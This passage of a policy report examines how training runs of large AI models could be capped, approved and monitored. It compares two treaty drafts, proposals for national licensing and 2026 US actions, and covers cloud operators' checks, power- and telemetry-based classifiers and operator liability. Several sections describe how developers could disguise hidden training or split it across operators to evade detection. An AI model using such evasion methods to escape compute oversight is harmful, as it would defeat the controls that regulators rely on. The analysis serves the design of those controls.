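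A low cap would itself slow some research. If, as Davidson describes, many methods show their value only in large runs, researchers limited to small experiments would miss some of them.

The restrictions could be useful even if they only slowed progress. Suppose they reduced the yearly gain from sixfold to about 2.4-fold, so that two years brought as much progress as one did before. It would then be 5.1 years, instead of 2.6, before a run at the draft's cap could match a 10²⁶ run from 2026. Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring devices to take two to five years to develop, so that would be enough time to finish them, though perhaps not to install them in existing chips.

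## How a run is approved before it starts

A cap rules out the largest training runs, but somebody must still decide whether a run in the monitored band below it may begin. Proposals differ on who decides, what the decision may be based on, and what happens if no decision is made.

### Notice, arithmetic and judgement

Under a notification rule, the developer must tell an authority about a planned run before starting it, but the authority can't refuse. Large American developers already had a duty of this kind in 2024, and Belfield takes it as the starting point for stricter rules.

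Checking a run against the cap only requires comparing its planned number of operations with the limit. Two competent people who agree on what counts as one run should reach the same answer, and an operator can often work it out from billing records.

Discretionary approval goes further, because the authority may refuse a run below the cap that it considers too risky. An operator is a poor choice for that decision because it earns money when the run goes ahead, may compete with the customer, and normally doesn't see the code. A national regulator can demand the code and answers to courts, but it may be lenient with its own country's leading firms, and foreign governments know this. An international body arouses less suspicion if states trust its staff. Otherwise, rival states may each insist on approving the run themselves.

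### Two drafts from one institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted two treaties with the same compute thresholds but considerably different approval procedures. One was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Under that draft, an international agency decides whether a training run may start. Under the other, a November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, rival states decide.

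| | Book's draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run | An international agency | US and Chinese inspectors at the facility, both in writing |
| Permitted methods | No list in the article on training | Only techniques on an approved list |
| If nobody answers | The run may start after 30 days, unless the agency extends its review | The run may not start |
| Remedy for delay | Appeal to the director or executive council | None in the article on training |
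| Who learns about a lawful run | The agency | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who grants exemptions | Two thirds of the executive council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |

The book's draft gives the agency 30 days for its review, but the agency can extend this by giving notice that it needs more time, and the draft doesn't limit the number of extensions. A state can appeal against excessive delay, but the appeal goes to the people who run the agency. The November draft sets no deadline.

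Thirty days is already long compared with the runs themselves. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²² FLOP, the smallest that needs approval, in about 17 minutes. A thousandth of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could complete about 60,000 such runs in a year. If developers applied for only a tenth of that number, officials would have to read the code for 16 runs a day. Under the book's draft, an overloaded agency would have to keep sending extension notices or let some runs start before anyone had read their code, whereas under the November draft the queue would grow. Drafters who fear that one mistaken approval could be fatal will prefer the queue, but the wait would heavily burden a university whose run is harmless.

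The drafts also distribute vetoes differently. In the November draft, the United States or China can stop any run in the monitored band, in any member state, by refusing to sign or by doing nothing. An Indian developer would need American and Chinese consent for a run in Bangalore, while India would have no say over runs in Texas. Scher and colleagues accept this inequality so that each of the two leading powers can verify compliance to its own satisfaction. Each could answer a petty refusal with one of its own. That threat might keep both reasonable in normal times, but during a trade dispute, retaliation could halt all training in the band.

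The agency in the book's draft keeps what it learns about declared runs secret unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every member state. Under the November draft, the technical body shares information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing so that they can make their own checks. Its staff read training data under supervision, their access is logged, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. These precautions suit patient records or bank data, which are hard to memorise, but they protect a clever training method less well, because an engineer who has read the code can remember the idea.

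### The list of approved techniques

The technique list in the November draft makes this leak less serious, though that isn't its main purpose. If the code contains only methods that the technical body has already approved, inspectors will find fewer valuable secrets in it.

A method is forbidden in the monitored band until the technical body adds it to the list of approved methods, and the United States or China can veto the addition. If the list follows the draft's broad definition of AI development methods, it will cover network design, the rule for adjusting the weights, data selection and generation, and how work is divided among chips. The definition excludes prompting (giving instructions to a finished model) because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

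The list lets inspectors check whether a method has an entry instead of judging whether it is dangerous, which is harder. How well this works depends on how specific the entries are. A single entry for "reinforcement learning" would allow almost anything. If every published variant needed its own entry, developers would have to consult an international body about routine fixes to their code.

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and the article on training lets them use unlisted methods, but the draft's separate ban on research would still forbid many of them. A harmless new method could be hard to add to the list, since its inventor would need evidence from larger runs, which can't use unlisted methods. The technical body could solve this by approving supervised trials.

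### Changes and pauses during a run

Because training seldom goes exactly to plan, the authority in both drafts approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports each one when making it. Neither article explains how to handle a larger change.

The authority may also ask for checkpoints and pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. A pause order has no time limit and can apply to a whole class of runs, such as all those using a method that has just produced an unexpected result.

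The November draft lets every member of the executive council veto the technical body's decisions, with no exception for pause orders. On a literal reading, both the United States and China must agree before an American run starts, but the United States alone could block an order to pause it. The draft doesn't say whether the Chinese inspector could then withdraw consent. Negotiators could fix this by letting either government's inspectors suspend a run they had approved.

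### One application from filing to closure

Suppose Canada has joined the November treaty and a Canadian company wants to train a translation model with 20 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The run would take 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 11 days on 500 H100-equivalents. The main steps below come from the draft, but the dates and the handling of the larger change are invented.

Canada reports the run to the technical body and supplies the code, the data and the compute estimate. Inspectors notice that the code selects training text by an unlisted method, and the company substitutes a listed one. The technical body gives the company advance permission to restart from a checkpoint after a fault, remove corrupted files and make smaller adjustments to the weights at each step. On day 25 both inspectors sign, and the operator lets the job start.

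Six days into training, the company finds that the model translates several smaller languages badly. The company wants to add 1.5 trillion tokens generated by another of its models, which has 120 billion parameters. This is not one of the approved changes, so it saves a checkpoint, stops the job and applies for permission.

Training on the extra text would bring the run to 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the cap. But writing the text takes another 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If that counts, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁴ and the change is unlawful. The draft has no rule on this, so to be cautious the inspectors assume it counts and offer to approve 1 trillion tokens instead, for a total of 8.4 × 10²³. The company accepts, and both inspectors sign again after four days.

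If the book's agency had treated the change as a new application, the company might have had to wait 30 days in the middle of a two-week job. Its 500 chips would have sat idle for a total of 360,000 chip-hours unless the operator found another customer for them.

The technical body then tests a checkpoint, finds that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computers, and orders a pause. The company traces the ability to a collection of security manuals, removes them from the remaining data, and trains the model further under supervision until it no longer helps with break-ins. The body allows the run to continue a week after ordering the pause.

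Training ends about 50 days after filing, and the chips have worked on the run for roughly 14 of those days. The technical body receives the final model. It should compare the operator's count of operations with the amended estimate and record every change to close the file. The approval should then expire, so the company must apply again before any further training of more than 10²² FLOP.

The company might have avoided much of this with an exemption. The November draft lets safe activities such as medical technology exceed the cap, and it allows the technical body to presume approval for them in the monitored band. The book's draft requires two thirds of the executive council to agree to an exemption, so six members of a council of nine could grant one over American or Chinese objections, which the November draft would not allow. Either procedure needs a narrow definition of each exempt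 activity, because a model trained on medicine and a lot of general text may be able to do much more than medicine.

### Approval based on risk

The treaty drafts set a cap and allow discretion over runs below it. Two proposals for national regulation base the decision mainly on the developer's evidence of safety.

Salvador's scheme in *Certified Safe* adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft types. A developer must obtain a Training Authorization before starting a run above some large compute threshold. The authorization sets out details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's capabilities will develop, and confirms that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.

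While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer runs these experiments after training. If the results satisfy the regulator, it issues a document setting the conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The developer's capability estimates give this regulator a forecast to compare with checkpoints. The treaty drafts don't require such a forecast. If the model is already as capable halfway through training as the developer predicted it would be at the end, the regulator has a specific reason to intervene. Salvador recommends such comparisons partly to find out how predictable training is.

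However, the developer learns the exact requirements for release only after training has begun, when it may already have spent tens of millions of dollars. It will then press the regulator to set requirements that the model can meet. It may also use the model internally without waiting for a certificate, and Salvador counts such unsanctioned deployment among the scheme's main challenges.

*Certified Safe* supports the comparison with aviation by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. This is good evidence that approval can work where regulators know what to test. It is weaker evidence that approval can work for AI, where Salvador lists choosing requirements and designing reliable experiments as unsolved problems.

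Belfield would introduce approval gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large runs and later submit a risk assessment. The assessment would cover expected capabilities, information security and testing plans, and might take the form of a safety case, a structured argument like those nuclear operators provide. Independent assessors could review it. Eventually the regulator would have to approve each large run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless the developer could show that the risks were low enough.

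He expects little extra work for developers, because they already plan runs of this size carefully and only a few companies attempt them, once or twice a year. That is plausible at the threshold he discusses, 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the start of the treaty's monitored band. A regulator with a handful of applications a year could study each one closely. But by Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would not have needed review. Belfield also wanted the threshold to rise over time.

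Both proposals require a forecast that Scher and colleagues think nobody can make with confidence. This limits what approval before training can achieve, but it is still useful because a regulator can check in advance whether the developer has secured its systems, can stop the run and has a serious plan for testing. Tests at the checkpoints have to show whether the model is becoming dangerous, so a risk-based permit should specify which results would stop the run.

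### What American lawmakers and officials did in 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

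Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the department's rules would require firms to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The charter therefore authorizes a company, while the final approval allows it to release a model. Firms would submit their plans early enough for the department to approve training runs in advance, but neither the press reports nor the sponsors' summary mentions a power to reject a plan or a separate permit for each run.

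The department might create such a permit itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, calls for "model review processes" that cover development as well as deployment, and for monitoring at every stage of a system's life. A department with those tasks could reasonably require approval before training, though a developer might challenge the rule in court if the statute didn't clearly authorise it.

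The bill's permanent ban would apply regardless of any approvals a firm held. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Since a developer can't test for either before training, a separate decision would still be needed on whether to allow the run. The bill is also unlikely to become law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

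The federal government's voluntary framework concerns the release of models, so a developer could follow it and still train a model of any size without asking anyone for approval. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described it as a way to evaluate advanced models before companies offer them to the public. It was still unclear how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether companies could really decline.

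Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains why people doubt that the administration's framework is voluntary. The June executive order behind it provides for government access to models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

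### Could a government abuse the power to refuse?

A government that can refuse training runs could use the power for purposes other than safety. It might delay a run by a company whose owner had criticised the president, or approve a favoured firm's run in a week and make a competitor wait months. The November draft also lets inspectors require changes to a run, without limiting their reasons. A government could demand that a foreign developer remove politically awkward history from its training data and present this as a technical condition.

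Companies could also capture the regulator. Only the largest developers know the newest methods well enough to advise on a technique list, and they might get their own methods added before a smaller competitor's. A safety case has a similar weakness if the regulator comes to treat the leading firm's paperwork as the standard for everyone.

Scher and colleagues' article on training includes one of the safeguards against abuse that they suggest, multilateral control, but it does not require reasons for a refusal or allow the developer to appeal. The obvious remedies are deadlines, published reasons and appeals, though each has drawbacks.

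Deadlines prevent an authority from blocking a project by ignoring it, but they can force hurried decisions. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. For large training runs, a missed deadline could count as a refusal that the developer may immediately appeal. This would prevent endless delay without letting an unreviewed run begin. Automatic approval after a missed deadline is easier to justify for small runs that use only listed techniques.

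Publishing the reasons for each decision makes favouritism easier to detect, especially if the authority also publishes how long the decision took. But full reasons might reveal a trade secret or draw attention to a dangerous method, so the authority could publish only the legal ground and a short explanation, and give the details to the developer and an appeal panel. The same approach would help with the technique list, because publishing every rejected method would spread knowledge that the treaty is meant to restrict.

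The American events of June 2026 can support either side of this argument. They show that officials can already use powers written for another purpose to block a model, so a statute with stated grounds and deadlines might restrain them. But they also suggest that a government would readily use a new veto, and a statute restrains officials only if courts enforce it quickly.

Appeals are hardest to allow when rival states can veto each other's runs. A national court can overrule a national regulator without destroying the system. But if an international panel could overrule China's refusal of an American run, China would lose the assurance that probably persuaded it to join. Negotiators could limit this conflict by restricting vetoes to a few written grounds, such as an unlisted technique, missing data or a worrying checkpoint. A panel could then decide whether an inspector had relied on one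 of those grounds, but leave the judgement of risk to the inspector. This would stop the crudest abuses, though a government that wanted to obstruct a rival could still say it refused because of risk.

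## Checking the job as well as the customer

After a training run is approved, someone still has to check what the chips are used for, because a customer check only establishes who is renting them. Suppose a software company rents 10,000 H100-equivalents to serve an existing model. The company is on no blacklist, its bank details are genuine and the operator has met its directors. If it used the chips for training instead, it could complete a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, and its customer file would still be accurate.

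An operator still needs the customer check that Egan and Heim proposed, because it must know whom to question about a suspicious job and which jobs belong to the same customer. It also needs a workload check to find the suspicious jobs.

### Four roles for operators

Heim and colleagues give operators four roles. The first is to secure models and data against theft. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought good ordinary practice would stop opportunistic attackers but not a state's hackers. The second is to keep records of customers and their usage, as operators already do for billing. The third is to check what customers declare against what they do, and the fourth is to enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access. In 2024 operators could already close an account easily, but they could not block a particular model because they could not see which model a customer was running.

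The paper separates record keeping from verifying because stored records need no active analysis, and investigators can return to them after an incident. It also separates verifying from enforcing, because an operator may have to act on police intelligence it could not have gathered itself, and because a mismatch in the records may deserve only a mild response, such as slowing a job while the customer explains it.

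### Four kinds of verification

An operator verifying a customer's identity sees names, official documents, payment details, tax numbers, and the devices and internet addresses used to log in. From these it can infer which legal entity is renting the chips and, with more work, who ultimately owns that entity. Heim and colleagues judged this likely feasible if the process was rigorous and covered only customers with access to large-scale compute. Customers can falsify much of this information, and AI tools now help them forge documents. Banks examine risky clients more closely and sometimes commission intelligence reports on the real owners. An operator could do that for a few dozen customers, but hardly for thousands.

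Workload classification means deciding whether a job is training, inference or something unrelated to AI. The operator can observe how many chips the job uses, how they are connected, how steadily they work and how much data passes to and from the internet. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run to keep tens of thousands of closely linked chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little outside traffic. Many of the six providers they interviewed already collected such data to improve their services.

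They thought classification was probably feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference. Academic classifiers had distinguished AI jobs with ten different model designs at 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly created those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They also warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every false alarm were reported to a regulator.

Compute accounting measures how much computing a job uses, whatever its purpose. Billing records give an upper limit through the hardware formula described earlier, while counters inside the chips, memory traffic and power consumption give closer estimates. Heim and colleagues considered this feasible. It is useful even when classification fails, because a customer cannot have trained a model with more compute than it rented. One H100 at full 8-bit speed takes about 1,400 hours to perform 10²² FLOP, where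 the draft treaty's monitored band begins. If a customer has used fewer H100-hours than that, the operator can rule out a training run in the band, provided the customer rents nowhere else.

Detailed workload verification checks a job's code and data, such as which dataset a developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. Operators normally cannot see either, and Heim and colleagues considered this kind of check impossible in 2024 without direct access to customers' files. They hoped confidential computing would change this. The technique runs a job in a protected area of the hardware that even the operator cannot read, and the hardware can issue a signed statement about what is running there. A customer could then prove one fact about its job while keeping the rest secret. Nvidia's H100 already had such an area, but nobody had fully validated the technique for this use.

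### Recent tests of workload classification

Training leaves physical traces because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text and also changes the model's weights. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use during inference also varies, but *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes that variation as random. Three studies from 2026 looked for these traces at increasing distances from the chip.

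Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

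Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier against them. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, even when the disguise was new to it. In the last round they let the evader study the classifier, and up to 94% of the disguised training went undetected. After retraining on some of these new disguises, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of training hidden by the others. An authority would have good reason to keep its own classifier secret, although Rahman and Tajdari published theirs so that others could look for weaknesses.

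The largest machine tested had only eight chips. The method also depends on genuine readings. A customer who rents chips has little control over what the operator measures, but a dishonest operator could forge the figures it gives an inspector unless the hardware prevented this.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier that had not been trained on the disguise still caught at least 99% of training under three of them. Under the fourth, which mixed small changes to a model with ordinary inference, it caught between 48% and 88%.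 An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they had designed the rule with this disguise in mind.

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large task at a site with 10,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead examines what one meter on a whole facility's power supply could detect. On simulated data, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight kinds of disguise hid much. Its strongest version concealed training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small experiment, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93%.

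These results are promising but come from a model of a datacenter. The meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so a finished model working through a large batch of documents might set it off. An operator might also install equipment that smooths the site's power consumption to protect the grid, which could hide the rhythm unless inspectors put another meter closer to the chips. The method works best at a site that has declared only inference, because where some training is lawful, the rhythm does not show whether a run has approval or how large it is.

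Inspectors cannot work out the size of a run from its total energy use either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the same team (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measured how much the energy used per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varies with the number format, the data and the voltage. The operator controls all three, so it could do its declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power reading could not rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared format over the same period. If inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. At a site with 10,000 H100s, even 5.9% would leave room for 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days, if the same percentage applied to those chips. Meters are therefore better for detecting hidden training than for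 enforcing a cap.

Classification may also get harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of training and inference may become less distinct as the two converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since the model generates text as part of its training. An operator that classified each job separately could record that text generation as inference.

### How many innocent jobs would a classifier flag?

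Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose an operator handles 10,000 jobs a month that customers have declared as something other than training, and ten of them are secretly training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag:

hidden training runs: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

innocent jobs: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

Only about 3% of the flagged jobs would be training. If the operator reported every flagged job, the regulator would receive 306 reports about innocent customers each month.

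The calculation applies the error rates to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari scored 30-second periods. A day contains 2,880 of these, so an innocent job would average about 88 false alarms a day. An operator would have to judge a job by all its readings together, as Kimpson and colleagues do with their power meter. If a job classifier matched their daily rates of 87% detection and 0.1% false alarms, it would flag about nine hidden runs and ten innocent jobs.

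Counting each job's compute before running the classifier would also reduce false alarms, and operators can already do it. Suppose billing records showed that only 500 of the 10,000 jobs, including the ten hidden runs, were large enough to reach the monitored band. The original classifier would then flag about 15 innocent jobs instead of 306. The operator could ask those customers what they were doing and contact the authority only if an answer did not fit the records.

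### Matching a running job to its approval

Many training jobs will be lawful, so the operator also has to check each one against what the authority approved. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they intend to run, and that operators check the declarations automatically and follow up when the result is uncertain. An operator could also refuse to release the chips until it sees proof of approval.

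For example, the company training the Canadian translation model described earlier first applied to use 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 11 days on 500 H100-equivalents. The authority could give the approval a number, and the operator would record every job, restart and later stage under that number and keep a running total of the compute used. The operator could warn the company as the total approached the approved amount, then stop the job when the total reached it. A total well below the estimate would also be worth asking about, because the company might have done part of the training elsewhere.

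At full 8-bit speed, the 500 chips could perform 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 11 days, almost twice the approved amount. The running total would therefore require measurements of how heavily the chips were used, as well as billing records.

None of these records would show that the company was training the model it had described. A different model of the same size would use almost the same number of chips, hours and operations. The inspectors have seen the approved code but the operator has not, so neither can check alone that the running code matches it. With confidential computing, the hardware could produce a digital fingerprint of the code it was running, and the inspectors could compare this with the fingerprint of the approved code. Even a small correction changes the fingerprint, so the company would have to register new versions as it fixed faults. Until such a system is reliable, inspectors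 would have to examine the running code themselves or rerun parts of the job.

### Runs split among several operators

A running total at one operator counts only the computing done on that operator's chips. If a developer trained a model in four stages of 3 × 10²³ FLOP each, using a different operator for every stage, each operator would see a job well below the cap, although the whole run took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

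Some bank customers do something similar with cash, making several smaller deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report. This is called structuring. Each deposit looks ordinary, and only somebody who can see all the accounts will notice the pattern. A training run is harder to split than a deposit, because there are far fewer large cloud providers than banks and the parts of a run depend on each other. Successive stages must pass on the partly trained weights, and sites that train at the same time must exchange results.

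In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to pool the records. Each operator compares a job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. Operators report large jobs to a central body, identifying each customer by number rather than name. For each customer, the body adds together jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

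For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging any single job of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, so that the parts of a split training run still appear in the records. They accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. Their strongest argument is that a developer can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but cannot remove the operations that training needs. Simple thresholds like this may therefore be harder to evade than a classifier that looks for patterns.

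The method has not been tested in the field, and its designers acknowledge that it could miss sites that train almost independently and exchange very little data. They thought this unlikely to work for leading models, partly because the decentralised runs they cited had produced models of at most about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has more than 70 times as many. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes another run over the internet, INTELLECT-1, in which sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and predicts that such splitting will be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. Companies that secretly worked together would have different customer numbers, so the central body would need to know who owned each company.

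Pooling works better with a high limit than a low one. Finding the parts of a run at the bottom of the draft treaty's monitored band, with the same hundredfold margin, would require operators to report jobs as small as 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can complete in 14 hours.

Heim and colleagues made a related argument for a threshold just above the largest existing models. Since a new generation typically takes about ten times as much compute as the last, an evader would have to split a run among more than ten operators to stay below the threshold at each. The argument doesn't work for a cap set below today's models, because an evader could split a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP between just two operators. Pooling operators' records is therefore essential with a low cap. A central body should do the pooling, because operators compete with one another and could learn about their rivals' customers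 if they exchanged records directly.

### The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. As Lu explains in *Compute Monitoring* (2025), providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses.

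The proposal combined a customer check with a limited workload check, but it set no cap and required no approval. It also did not apply to domestic customers, since Executive Order 14110 relied on American developers to report their own large runs. Critics cited by Heim and colleagues thought that identifying every foreign customer, however small, would invade privacy and do little against cyberattacks. The proposal also failed to explain how anyone would decide what a model might be able to do.

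President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed much of the proposal's legal basis. The proposal also drew on an order from his first term, so the revocation did not automatically end it, but Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has a narrower purpose.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers may object to workload checks even if their work is lawful, because their training data may include patients' records or a new training method may be valuable to a competitor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and confidential computing, and their policies limit when they may look at customers' data.

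Lu argues that the US Constitution limits how far the government could make datacenter operators monitor their customers. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a private operator might count as the government's agent if it had no reason of its own to monitor its customers. Customers who encrypt their data have a stronger claim to privacy. American courts give less protection to information that people have handed to a business, but Lu thinks this exception may cover usage figures and not encrypted content.

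The First Amendment protects free speech, including the freedom not to speak. Lu thinks the government can probably require operators to report routine figures on compute, but sees a problem with requiring them to give subjective opinions, such as whether a customer's model is dangerous. Lu also treats computer code as expression, so an order to write software that decrypts customers' data would probably be compelled speech.

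This is a prediction about how courts would treat laws that mostly do not exist yet. If it is right, compute accounting is fairly safe from legal challenge, but requiring operators to read customers' code is not. Pre-approval avoids part of the conflict because developers hand over their own code to the authority. They might still argue in court that the government cannot demand trade secrets in return for permission to train.

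One reply to the privacy objection is that a high threshold affects very few customers, most of them large companies. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, an operator could ignore anyone who had used less than about 14 million H100-hours. This reply is much weaker for the draft treaty, whose monitored band starts at 1,400 H100-hours, an amount a small university group could easily use.

Another reply is that operators need only coarse data. Billing records do not show the content of a job, and Rahman and Tajdari's chip readings do not include weights, training data or code. It is harder to predict how a court would treat readings taken every second inside a customer's chips, which fall constitutionally somewhere between a bill and the content of a job.

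Confidential computing is another answer to the objection. It lets a customer prove that it is running approved code without showing the code to the operator. The content of the job is hidden, but the operator can still count compute because it can see how many chips the job uses and for how many hours.

More detailed measurements could expose information that encryption is meant to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used physical signals from hardware to recover a model's design and weights and to reconstruct users' text. Their own probe took ten million readings a second, whereas Kimpson and colleagues' facility meter needs only about two. An authority that relied on power meters should therefore limit how much detail inspectors may record and how long they may keep it.

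## When the operator is liable for a customer's run

Even good checks will miss some forbidden training runs. When that happens, the developer is the main offender, but the operator supplied the chips and was paid for them, so the law must also settle when the operator has to pay. A lenient rule gives operators little reason to check their customers, while a harsh one can make them refuse lawful customers or report nearly everyone.

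### Four standards and three cases

Under a knowing-help standard, an operator is liable only if it knew a run was forbidden and kept supplying chips. The authority has to prove what somebody at the company knew, which is often hard.

Under a negligence standard, a court compares the operator's checks with those a reasonable operator would have made. In a new industry, nobody can be sure what a court will consider reasonable. Under strict liability, the operator pays if a run above the cap took place on its chips, however careful it was.

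A safe harbour is a defence that protects an operator from liability if it followed a set procedure, whatever the customer did. The procedure might require it to verify the customer, match every large job to an approval number, keep a running total of FLOP and review alerts within a day. Some other standard must apply to operators that skip the procedure, and the table below assumes strict liability.

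The standards give different results in three cases:

- **The skilled liar.** A company with genuine papers rents 2,000 H100-equivalents to serve an existing model. It uses them for a nine-day training run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, disguised so well that the operator's classifier takes it for inference.
- **The unread data.** A customer has declared inference, but the operator's usage data show three weeks of steady load and almost no outside traffic. Nobody at the operator looks at the data.
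- **The drifting run.** The authority has approved a run of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Restarts after faults push the true total to 1.03 × 10²⁴, just over the draft treaty's cap, but the operator's measurements are 10% too low and show about 9.3 × 10²³.

| Standard | Skilled liar | Unread data | Drifting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing help | Not liable | Liable only if the operator deliberately avoided finding out | Not liable |
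| Negligence | Not liable if its checks were reasonable | Liable | Liable only if a reasonable operator would have measured better |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Safe harbour | Not liable | Liable, because it skipped the review | Not liable if its meter met the required standard |

A knowledge standard can reward an operator for not looking, as the unread data show. American internet law once created a similar incentive. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts two cases about defamatory material posted by users. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor and ruled in its favour because it had no reason to know what the material said. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened its message boards. Trying to remove bad material therefore left a company worse off, until Congress overrode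 the Prodigy decision in 1996.

Strict liability has a different drawback, as the drifting run shows. An operator that knows its meter may read 10% low would have to stop every job at a reading of 9 × 10²³, so developers would lose a tenth of their allowance even when the meter was right. A safe harbour can address this by setting how accurate the meter must be and the reading at which the operator must stop the job.

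But with a fixed procedure, evaders also know what operators will check, and operators have no reason to do more. The authority would need to update the procedure often, and it should deny protection to an operator that completed every step but knew the run was forbidden.

### Failing to check and causing harm

An operator that fails to check breaches its duty even if no one is hurt. An authority could fine an operator that had data but didn't read it, even if the customer's model turned out to be useless.

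Liability for harm comes later and usually involves different people. Suppose criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers two years after the run. The hospital would have to show that the training operator's failure helped cause its loss. The operator could reply that the customer would have trained the model elsewhere, or that the criminals had stolen the weights and run them on another company's chips.

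The amounts also differ, because a fine for poor checking can reflect how careless the operator was, while damages reflect the size of the loss, which may have little to do with carelessness. If operators were strictly liable for all later harm, each would in effect be insuring the public against models it had never examined. It makes more sense to fine operators for poor checking and reserve liability for later harm mainly for those that knew what they were helping to build. A safe harbour should also specify which kind of liability it covers, since an operator might otherwise satisfy the regulator and still face a ruinous claim from the hospital.

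### Do cloud operators make suitable gatekeepers?

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed a general theory of this kind of responsibility in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He mainly had in mind lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain quotes his four conditions for using it, and cloud operators meet some more fully than others.

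Kraakman would use gatekeeper liability only against serious misconduct that workable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter. A large AI company has a known address and a lot to lose, so direct penalties may be enough. Operator liability is most useful where direct penalties work badly, as they do against a shell company, a customer in an uncooperative country, or a developer who expects the model to be worth more than any fine.

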